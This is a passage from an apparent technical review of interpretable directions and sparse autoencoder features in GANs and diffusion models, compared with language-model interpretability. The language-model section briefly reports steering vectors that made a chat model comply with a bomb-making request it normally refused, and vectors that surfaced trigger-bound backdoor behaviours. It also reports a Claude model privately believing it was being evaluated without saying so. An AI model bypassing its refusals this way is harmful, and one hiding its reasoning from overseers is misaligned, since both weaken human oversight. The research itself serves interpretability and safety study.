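| GANSpace | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.19 / 0.12 | 0.16 / 0.16 | 0.19 |
| SeFa | 0.14 / 0.08 | 0.22 / 0.31 | 0.20 / 0.18 | 0.45 |
| DeepSpectral | 0.10 / 0.12 | 0.40 / 0.36 | 0.16 / 0.09 | 0.35 |
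| Voynov and Babenko | 0.11 / 0.09 | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.07 / 0.10 | 0.14 |
| DisCo (Ren and colleagues only) | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.22 | Not tested |

All the scores are well below 1, so these directions only partly recover the factors. Still, there is some evidence that ordinary generators have useful built-in assumptions. On Isaac3D, SeFa scored 0.45, while two GANs trained specifically for disentanglement scored 0.33 and 0.40, although the result comes from a single StyleGAN2. Neither comparison reports scores for random directions in W, so it is unclear how much of each score is due to the search rather than the space. The space does matter, since DisCo scored 0.55 in W and 0.24 in Z in a test with one random seed.

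Voynov and Babenko's search did badly, perhaps because it was limited to ten directions. Khrulkov and colleagues point out that the method doesn't rank directions, so it can't find a larger set and select the best ten. In Voynov and Babenko's own experiments on BigGAN, small sets also had a lower share of interpretable directions.

The ranking can depend on the score. DisCo's additional term raised MIG from 0.13 to 0.55 on 3D Shapes, but raised another common score, DCI, only from 0.68 to 0.73. DCI measures whether each number encodes a single factor, so it does not penalize two numbers that both encode size, while MIG does. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) also found systematic differences between such scores.

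Results on simple objects may not carry over to photographs. When Ren and colleagues used classifiers to score edits to four facial attributes, DisCo again came first with 0.59, but Voynov and Babenko's search came second with 0.55. The other three methods scored between 0.52 and 0.53.

### Baselines, raters and classifiers

There is no complete list of the true factors in photographs, so researchers use partial tests. The simplest is to compare a discovered direction with random ones. A fair comparison uses random directions of the same length, applied to the same layers and searched just as thoroughly. On PGGAN, for example, people rated Voynov and Babenko's learned directions almost the same as random ones.

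What human ratings show depends on what the raters are asked. Vali and Bäckström (2024), in *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization*, asked 20 people to rank edits from four methods. The raters knew the intended change, such as "smile", and judged how convincing it was and how well the edit preserved the rest of the face. This tests whether one method's direction fits its label better than the other methods' directions do. It doesn't show what the raters would have called the change themselves, which is what Wang and Ponce asked their participants.

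Classifiers can test a direction's name on many more images. Vali and Bäckström moved 1,000 faces 20 steps forward and 20 steps back along each direction. They correlated the step number with classifier scores for seven attributes, then scaled the correlations so their absolute values added up to 1. For GANSpace's "smile" direction, smiling had a share of only 0.005, compared with 0.53 for age and 0.36 for race. For SeFa's smile direction, smiling had a share of 0.46.

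This is a serious warning about the GANSpace label, but the test has weaknesses of its own:

- The longest shifts changed the person. On a scale where 1 means the same face, identity similarity for GANSpace's smile direction fell to 0.29. If a smile appears at first and vanishes as the face breaks down, the correlation is low even though short edits work. Yüksel and colleagues had found that GANSpace could add a smile.
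- The shares don't measure the size of a change. Vali and Bäckström's own hair colour direction had its largest share, 0.47, for smiling. Yet identity similarity was still 0.83 at the longest shifts, so the face changed relatively little.
- None of the seven attributes was hair colour, so the test could only find side effects of that direction.

A classifier can also fail on images from an unfamiliar generator. Xu and colleagues wanted to measure how well a single SAE feature could remove an artistic style. The style classifier released with UnlearnCanvas recognised only 9.9 percent of styles in unedited images from one of their generators and 9.5 percent from the other. If they had used it, about 90 percent of styles would have counted as "removed" before any edit. They trained new classifiers, which reached 77.5 and 66.7 percent, and kept only the ten of 50 styles that the new classifiers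 recognised reliably.

### Agreement across training runs

If a feature reflects the data or the generator, it should reappear when someone repeats the search. Locatello and colleagues tested this kind of stability on more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, using six training methods, six strengths of the disentanglement penalty and 50 random seeds on each of seven datasets. The training method explained 37 percent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

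Researchers could not reliably identify lucky runs without labels, whether they used reconstruction error or the other label-free measures. When both datasets used the same score, settings chosen with labels on one dataset did at least as well on the other as randomly chosen settings in only 59 percent of trials.

These networks learned their representation from scratch, whereas a search of a finished generator keeps the generator fixed, which removes one source of variation. Eight attributes recurred in every search of the CT scan generators, which is encouraging. But Schön and colleagues left out directions too entangled to have a clear main effect, so the agreement covers only the directions that were easiest to recognise.

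There is less evidence for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in image generators. Xu and colleagues trained each of their 150 SAEs with a single seed. They cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features when only the seed changes. Xu and colleagues did repeat an edit with different starting noise, which tests whether a feature works on other images, but not whether another SAE would contain it.

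Agreement across repeated runs is not enough either. It rules out accidents of training, but not errors that the method's criterion produces every time. Principal component analysis, for example, can mix two attributes in the same way in each run.

### Choosing examples and names afterwards

Researchers named most published directions after looking at the edited images. A reviewer of GANSpace asked how many directions Härkönen and colleagues had examined before calling one "glasses". The number matters because StyleGAN has 87,552 combinations of component and layer range. If one in a thousand happened to resemble a glasses edit on a few test faces, about 88 would be candidates, and many of those might fail on other faces.

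Selecting which images to show has a similar effect. An edit that works on 30 percent of faces succeeds on about 12 of 40, which is enough to fill a figure with successes.

Search effort can also distort comparisons between methods. Vali and Bäckström fit a chain of straight segments through W and treat each segment as a candidate direction. They found their smile direction by looking at images along a chain of 4,095 segments, whereas for SeFa they examined only the first 25 directions. Raters clearly preferred their method for smiles, but the best of 4,095 candidates would probably beat the best of 25 even if both sets were equally good on average.

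A blind protocol separates finding a direction from testing it. For example, researchers could

1. name the direction, and fix its layers and strength, on one set of images;
2. apply it to new, randomly generated images and keep every result;
3. mix in edits made with random directions of the same length in the same layers;
4. have people judge the images without knowing which direction made them.

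The second step gives a success rate instead of selected successes, and the third shows how often chance produces an equally good result. The fourth keeps raters from seeing a smile because they expect one. In DifFRACT's dog and cat experiment, the success rate fell from 100 to 36 percent in the later blind test, although that test was also larger. Even a blind test cannot correct for how researchers chose which features to test, unless they report how many they considered.

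### 150 dictionaries and 1,000 edits

In D-Scope, which Xu and colleagues published in September 2026, a text query selects the feature before anyone sees an edit, which removes one opportunity for hand-picking. The study also compares many more SAEs than earlier work on image generators did. Xu and colleagues trained 150 SAEs on two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, covering five layers, three types of SAE and five ways of preparing the activations. Each SAE maps 1,152-dimensional activations to 18,432 features.

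Explained variance was a poor guide to the number of usable features, as with Shabalin and colleagues' SAEs for FLUX.1. One TopK SAE on the third block of Nitro-1-PixArt explained 99.97 percent of the variance, but only 1.5 percent of its features, or about 280, had been active in the last 256,000 training examples. Xu and colleagues sampled 184 of its features and found only one that was active in at least 64 of 1,000 images. In all 30 comparisons, SAEs for the deepest layer tested explained less variance than matching SAEs for the shallowest layer but used more of their features.

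Starting training with the SAE's learned constant set to the average activation, instead of zero, increased the share of active features in every comparison. In the middle layer of SANA-Sprint, that share rose from 20 to 86 percent for SAEs with an L1 penalty.

To choose a feature by text, Xu and colleagues first find the 64 images in which each feature is most active and crop a patch around its most active location in each image. SigLIP 2, a network that compares images and text as CLIP does, turns the patches into vectors, and their weighted average represents the feature. In direct retrieval, the query "red dress" selects the feature whose average is closest to the embedding of those words. This can pick a feature for dresses in general, so contrastive retrieval first subtracts the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress", which leaves mostly the colour.

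The edit adds the feature's decoder direction, scaled to unit length and written u, to the activations h inside the outline of the object:

h′ = h + ρR · u

R is the typical length of an activation at that denoising step, and ρ is the strength. The benchmark has 1,000 cases, with 100 changes each tested in ten contexts. The changes cover colour, material, pattern, appearance and shape (such as opening a closed umbrella). In half of the contexts the original prompt doesn't specify the attribute, and in the other half it specifies a different value, such as a green dress when the query is "red dress".

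The score is the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the query and the region around the object. The main reference is a direction equal to the difference in average activations inside the outline between two images, one for the original prompt and one for the desired result. The table gives average gains, multiplied by 1,000, for SAEs from the middle layer. The last column shows results for SANA, a slower model that takes more steps, using SAEs trained on SANA-Sprint.

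| | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct retrieval, average of 15 SAEs | 21.8 | 17.9 | 19.8 |
| Contrastive retrieval, average of 15 SAEs | 30.6 | 19.9 | 28.4 |
| Contrastive retrieval, best SAE | 33.4 | 22.6 | 30.0 |
| Direction from paired images | 38.8 | 29.0 | 34.8 |
| New image from the target prompt | 37.9 | 36.4 | 39.3 |

With the best SAE, a single feature achieved 86, 78 and 86 percent of the gain from paired images. The averages over all 15 SAEs were 79, 69 and 82 percent, which are better estimates for someone who doesn't know in advance which SAE will do best.

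All these gains except those in the last row are inflated, because Xu and colleagues tried ten strengths for each case and kept the one with the highest score. If an edit had no systematic effect and the scores varied independently with a standard deviation of s, the best of ten attempts would still average 1.54s above the original. Scores at neighbouring strengths are related, so the real inflation is probably smaller. A row for random directions would have shown how large it is, but the table for this benchmark doesn't have one. Xu and colleagues also use SigLIP 2 to select the feature, choose the strength and score the result, so any blind spots it has affect all three steps. On SANA-Sprint, the paired-image direction even scored higher than generating a new image from the target prompt, which involved no choice of strengths.

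The comparison between the two kinds of retrieval is more trustworthy because both had the same choice of strengths and the same scoring. Contrastive retrieval had the higher average gain in all 45 comparisons, so which feature the query selects matters.

A better change in the target region did not reliably come with less change elsewhere. Xu and colleagues measured the perceptual difference outside the outline, leaving a margin of 12 pixels. Compared with direct retrieval, contrastive retrieval reduced this difference for 8 of 15 SAEs on SANA-Sprint and 14 of 15 on Nitro-1-PixArt, but increased it for all 15 on SANA. The researchers suggest that the patches show what activates a feature, while side effects depend on what its decoder direction adds to the model. The way they chose the strength also plays a part, because they used outside changes only to break ties. In one example, doubling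 the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 brought no further gain in the target region but nearly doubled the change outside it.

The style-removal experiment had the kind of control that the editing benchmark lacked. Xu and colleagues suppressed one feature per style, then repeated the test with a different style's feature. For each generator, they used the best SAE among those that left other styles and objects largely intact. Suppressing the matching feature removed the style in 53.8 percent of images on SANA-Sprint and 44.0 percent on Nitro-1-PixArt, compared with 3.5 and 1.2 percent for the mismatched feature. The effect is therefore specific to the chosen feature, but it varied greatly between styles. On SANA-Sprint, suppression worked well for mosaics and hardly at all for neon lines, while on Nitro-1-PixArt the reverse was true.

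## Comparison with feature discovery in language models

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and circuit tracing both came to image generators from research on language models. In 2023, Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. used SAEs to find features in language models. Bricken et al., in a paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The first SAEs for h-space followed in 2024. Circuit tracing took a little over a year to reach image generators. Ameisen et al. used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers, while DifFRACT has a separate transcoder for each block and stream.

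Language model researchers seem to have reinvented some ideas from GAN research. Andrew Mack, who developed the clearest example, hadn't heard of NoiseCLR until a reader pointed it out.

### Vectors with a large downstream effect

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, add a vector θ to the residual stream at an early layer and train it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. For a single prompt, the simplest form of the objective is

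maximise Σₜ ‖hₜ(θ) − hₜ(0)‖², subject to ‖θ‖ = R

Here hₜ(θ) is the later layer's activation at token t with the vector added, and hₜ(0) is the activation without it. An exponent larger than 2 concentrates the change on a few tokens. The objective doesn't specify any behaviour, so a person has to read the model's answers to find out what each vector does.

If R is very small, hₜ(θ) − hₜ(0) is approximately Jₜθ, where Jₜ is the Jacobian from the early layer to the later one at token t. The sum is then θᵀ(Σₜ JₜᵀJₜ)θ, and the best θ is the leading eigenvector of the matrix in brackets. This is the calculation that Ramesh and colleagues used on GANs, summed over tokens. But the useful vectors are not small. In most examples, Mack and Turner found an intermediate length that gave fluent and different answers, though they had feared that short vectors would do nothing and long ones would produce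 gibberish. Mack also tried the leading eigenvectors of the objective near θ = 0 on one prompt and a small model, and they did nothing interesting at any length. That is only one test, but it suggests that the search depends on nonlinear effects that the Jacobian at θ = 0 doesn't describe.

The objective has many local maxima, so different random starts lead to different vectors. In the main experiment, Mack and Turner trained 32 perpendicular vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat with one prompt, a request for bomb-making instructions that the model normally refuses. Most of the vectors only reworded the refusal. Two made the model answer as if the question were about a fantasy game, and two made it comply. Subtracting one of the last two made the model refuse to explain how to tie shoes.

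Another vector, trained on a single arithmetic problem, made the small model Qwen-1.8B-Base reason step by step and raised its accuracy on other problems of the same kind from 11 to 63 percent. This is the best evidence that such a vector can have a general effect, because most of the other results are example conversations. The method also exposed hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had tied to a trigger, without using the trigger, but it failed to expose subtler behaviours.

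Random vectors of the same length usually just rephrased the answer, if they changed it at all. Random steps in h-space were similarly unhelpful.

Training the vectors to be perpendicular helped Mack and Turner find varied behaviours, but it doesn't guarantee variety. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, a 2024 follow-up, starts from one vector and searches for others that are perpendicular to it and to each other but have much the same effect. These vectors could all contain the same "code" direction, mixed with other directions that do nothing, but each could contain only a little of it. If 800 perpendicular vectors of length 1 each have a component c along one shared direction, then 800c² cannot exceed 1, so c is at most about 0.035. Either a component this small is enough to make the model write code, or many different directions lead to the same behaviour.

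Language model researchers also use Jacobians to read activations. The Jacobian lens averages Jacobians over many token positions to identify the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. Very noisy gradients at some positions spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, therefore cluster the activations, fit a separate Jacobian to each cluster, and combine the Jacobians with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. They present the improvement as preliminary. Park and colleagues had earlier found a related problem in diffusion models, where averaging directions over images became unreliable near the end of denoising.

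### Principal components of contrasting prompts

GANSpace computes principal components from a random sample. Representation engineering (Zou et al., 2023), the best-known counterpart for language models, uses pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they tell the model to be honest or dishonest. It subtracts the activations for one prompt in each pair from those for the other, then takes the first principal component of the differences.

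The order of subtraction affects whether principal component analysis can find the honesty direction. Suppose honesty shifts the activations by d, so each difference is d plus some noise. If every subtraction runs the same way, the average difference is d, and principal component analysis removes it when it centers the data. If the order varies at random, about half of the differences contain +d and the rest contain −d. The average is then close to zero, and the shift adds ‖d‖² to the variance along its own direction. The first principal component follows d if ‖d‖² is large compared with the variance of the noise.

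The choice of prompts therefore determines which concept the method finds. Mack and Turner point out that even without labels, such methods need carefully constructed contrasts, and that researchers mostly use them to look for particular concepts, such as truth. This makes representation engineering more like Kwon and colleagues' search with pairs of descriptions than like GANSpace. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* replaces labelled data with a form of probability weighting, but Cyberey, Ji and Evans also chose the concept, gender, in advance.

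### How the two searches differ

A GAN's latent code determines the whole image and has a known distribution, so researchers can draw codes at random and get a representative sample of everything the generator makes. A language model instead takes a sequence of tokens as input. Its activations depend on the texts that researchers choose, so they will miss any feature that matters only for other texts. Diffusion models are in between, because their starting noise has a known distribution but their internal activations don't.

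GAN searches returned at most a few hundred directions, while an SAE for a single layer of a language model typically has tens of thousands of features. Most of this difference probably comes from the training data. A GAN trained on faces has to represent a moderate number of attributes, and nearly every image has some value for each of them. Web text covers a huge number of subjects, each of them rare. Text-to-image models have similarly broad training data, and the SAEs trained on them are similar in size to those for language models.

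Features in image models are much quicker to check than features in language models, because a row of pictures shows at a glance that a feature turns a head. To judge a language model feature, someone has to read several passages with and without it, and the difference may be only a slight preference for certain words. Researchers therefore usually have another language model describe the feature and test the description.

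However, a language model's features can also be interpreted through its vocabulary. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) multiply a feature's decoder direction by the matrix that converts the final activations into a score for every possible next token. The highest scores show which tokens the feature promotes, without running the model on any text. For example, one feature of Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice". This test has no counterpart in image generators, because they output numbers for pixels or compressed patches, which have no names.

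Liu and Deng found that about a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models promoted a coherent group of tokens. That figure depends partly on their definition of coherence, since they set each of its three thresholds at the median of one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from almost zero in the first layers to more than half in the last. They then removed features while the model was running, and compared each coherent feature with another that was active at the same place with similar strength. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the model and layer, removing the coherent feature had a larger effect on the score of its top token. The remaining features may still be meaningful, since some may influence where later layers attend, which a list of tokens can't show.

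### What activates a feature and what it causes

A left-to-right language model computes each position once, to predict the next token. A diffusion model recomputes every location at each denoising step, and its output there describes that same location. A diffusion model feature that is active on a dog's ear can therefore help draw that ear, while a language model feature that is active on the word "cat" has to help predict what comes after it.

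Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, measured how often the two meanings differ, using SAE features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B. In their illustration, a feature is active on "cat" and "kitten" but promotes "cute" and "lovely". An automated agent writes one description of what activates a feature and another of what it causes, then revises them until they pass two tests:

- For the first description, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and closely related prompts that should not. At least 80 percent of each group must behave as predicted.
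- For the second, the agent changes the feature's strength and records which tokens become more or less likely. The description gains points for the promoted tokens it covers and loses points for suppressed tokens that it wrongly includes.

Among features with reliable descriptions of both their inputs and their outputs, the two meanings differed in 70.7 percent. A label based only on the texts that activate a feature would therefore usually be a poor guide to its effect. The figure depends on automated judgements. A second language model that checked the scores for output descriptions agreed with 87 percent of the pass decisions. The figure also includes mild shifts, like the one from cats to affectionate words, which are expected in a model that predicts the next token.

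There is no comparable count for image generators, but some evidence suggests a closer match between what activates a feature and what it produces. Surkov and colleagues labelled features using images that activated them, and the labels fitted the images made by turning those features on almost as well. That comparison uses a coarse average CLIP score, so many individual features could still differ. Mazur and colleagues' "dog suppressor" is one likely exception, since it is active on the word "dog" but seems to work against cats. Xu and colleagues test retrieved features by steering, citing language model research by Arad and colleagues that separates features that respond to a concept from features that produce it.

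### Language models that generate by diffusion

The comparison so far mixes two differences, because image generators produce pictures instead of text and generate by denoising instead of from left to right. Diffusion language models isolate the second difference. During training, a random share of the tokens in a text is replaced with a mask marker, and the model predicts the missing tokens. To write a text, the model starts with masked positions, fills them in, masks some of them again, and repeats with fewer masks each time.

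In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two diffusion language models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and on two ordinary language models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. All the SAEs had about 16,000 features and used the same training texts. For the diffusion models, they trained one set of SAEs on masked positions and another on visible ones. Image diffusion models don't offer this choice because noise covers every location equally.

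Wang and colleagues steer a diffusion language model by adding a feature's decoder direction at each of 30 denoising steps. They score the steering as C + 0.3P, where C is the gain in a rating of how strongly the text expresses the concept, and P is the relative fall in perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. The table gives the results for one pair of models.

| Layer | 1 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 23 | 27 |
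|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B (left to right) | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| Dream-7B, SAE for masked tokens | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Dream-7B, SAE for visible tokens | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.38 |

Dream had the higher score at most layers, but not always because the concept was stronger. In the first layer, the concept gain was 0.16 for Qwen and 0.13 to 0.14 for Dream, but Dream scored higher because steering harmed its fluency less. The concept gain differed greatly only in the deepest layer, where it was 0.03 for Qwen and 0.29 to 0.33 for Dream. This is probably because an edit so close to the output can have little effect in a single pass, while a diffusion model processes the whole text again at the next step. Wang and colleagues matched the text length and the range of steering strengths but could not match the number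 of passes, which is part of the difference between the models.

Repeated editing is not always better, since steering FLUX.1-schnell at every step caused artefacts in Shabalin and colleagues' experiments.

Replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction normally makes a language model's predictions worse. In the early layers of both diffusion models, it sometimes improved them, but this effect was much weaker or absent in the ordinary models. The improvement may be useful, but it complicates a common test of SAEs. Researchers often treat a small change in loss as a sign that the reconstruction is faithful, but a reconstruction that improves predictions has also changed what the model computes.

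In image diffusion models, layout comes before detail because Gaussian noise hides fine detail for longer than large shapes. Denoising alone doesn't produce this order in a diffusion language model, where a mask hides a whole token at once. The order there depends on the rule for choosing which tokens to fill in first. Wang and colleagues compared a random order with two rules that start with the tokens the model is most certain about. The strongest features changed less from step to step with the random order, while with the other two rules they changed in a more structured way and then settled.

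Vision-language models allow the opposite comparison, because one network processes both image and text tokens. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) took SAEs trained on the language model Llama 3.1 8B and continued training them on a version of the model that also receives images. SAEs trained on the text tokens left an average of 0.5 percent of the variance unexplained, while those trained on the image tokens left 3.7 percent, despite having nearly nine times as many training tokens. Image content was therefore harder to reconstruct even in the same network. However, the SAEs started with features learned from text, and a separate network converts the image tokens into a form the language model can use. The gap may reflect that conversion more than a general difference between pictures and text.

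### Known problems with sparse autoencoders

Researchers have tested SAEs much more thoroughly on language models than on image generators. SAEBench (Karvonen et al., 2025) scores more than 200 SAEs on reconstruction, sparsity, and practical tasks such as separating related concepts. SAEs with better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably do better on the practical tasks. In image research, explained variance was also a poor guide to the number of usable features among Xu and colleagues' 150 SAEs.

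AxBench, published by Wu and colleagues in 2025, compares SAEs with simpler ways to detect and steer concepts in Gemma-2 models. Prompting was the best way to steer, followed by fine-tuning. One of the best detection methods was to subtract the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. SAEs were not competitive at either task. The choice of features may be part of the reason, because Liu and colleagues found better features for steering by considering both their input and output meanings.

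The results for image generators are more mixed. Plain activation differences matched or beat SAE features in tests by Xu and colleagues and by Yeung and colleagues, but SAE features did better in most of the categories that Surkov and colleagues tested.

Feature splitting is another known problem. When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, one broad feature often becomes several narrow ones. A feature for mathematics might split into features for algebra and geometry. The number of features therefore depends on dictionary size as well as on the model. *SAEmnesia* raises a related objection to concept removal in image generators, that suppressing one feature may leave others for the same concept active. The image studies discussed here don't measure how splitting changes with dictionary size.

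Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" along (1, 0) and the word "short" along (0, 1), so that the activation for "short" is (1, 1). Two separate features reconstruct it with strengths of 1 each, for an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single feature with the decoder direction (1, 1)/√2 needs a strength of only 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "short" feature that includes the first letter. The general feature for words that start with S then does not activate on "short", and anyone relying on it would miss the word without warning.

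The same thing could happen in an image generator if a "flamingo" feature absorbed part of a "bird" feature. When Surkov and colleagues generated images from captions close to a feature's label, the feature was active in only 60 percent of them. Absorption would cause gaps like this, but so would a label broader than the feature, and the experiment doesn't distinguish them.

The most basic test is to apply the method to an untrained network. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) list SAEs among the methods that give plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. They cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that SAE features from random and trained language models received similar interpretability scores. Méloux and colleagues compare the problem to a 2009 brain imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead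 salmon in a scanner. A standard analysis, which tested many brain regions without correcting for chance results, found some that seemed to respond to emotional scenes.

An SAE can find a feature for a word even in a random network, because the network still receives real text and its activations depend on which word it receives. The score then reflects the structure of the text, not anything the network has learned. A random image generator would similarly pass on colours and edges from the noisy images it receives. Features for simple properties like these are therefore weak evidence of learning, and Shabalin and colleagues suspected that automated scoring favours such features.

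None of the SAE results for image generators described above includes such a baseline. The closest equivalent for GAN directions is Wang and Ponce's test with shuffled weights.

### From complete explanations to practical tools

Two leading laboratories have changed their interpretability research priorities. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress on them. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognised that it was being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

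Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team used to aim for a full account of a network's mechanisms, built from interpretable components, but now focuses more on work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations. Another reason is the need to investigate actual misbehaviour, including cyberattacks on real systems.

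*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic method that translates activations into text. Like an SAE, the method learns without labels by compressing and reconstructing activations, but its compressed form is text. One language model describes an activation, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both to reduce the reconstruction error. The descriptions became more informative during training, although the objective doesn't require them to be true or readable. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

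Both networks start as copies of the model under study, which works because that model can already process and generate text. An image generator would need separate networks for this. A spatial arrangement would also be hard to describe in a sentence, whereas a heat map of an SAE feature shows it directly.

Other researchers still hope for a full explanation but doubt that it requires SAEs. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers believed, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing ones. Part of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier. After changes to its architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had one neuron for cars, and larger ones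 had separate neurons for particular kinds of car, much as features split in larger SAEs. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main role, counting positive and negative activations separately.

An earlier project had found only 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons interpretable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the essay important but warns that the two percentages are not directly comparable. GANs do provide a precedent for finding a network's own units interpretable, since many single StyleSpace channels each control one region of the image.

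SAEs have an advantage when the question is not known in advance. Mack and Turner see their vectors as suited to a few important prompts, and SAEs as a large catalogue of what matters across the training data. The catalogue also lets researchers compare two versions of a model feature by feature. Naghashyar and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs give an incomplete picture that can vary between training runs, but consider them particularly effective for such comparisons. They looked for features that responded to image tokens and whose decoder directions had turned the most, to find out what a language model learns when it is trained to accept images. About 5 percent of more than a million features met both conditions, and some of these were active on questions about where objects are. Wang and colleagues found that the features of diffusion language models remained stable when the models were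 trained to follow instructions. Surkov and colleagues' SAEs for SDXL Turbo also worked on the standard SDXL model, so researchers could compare versions of an image generator in the same way.
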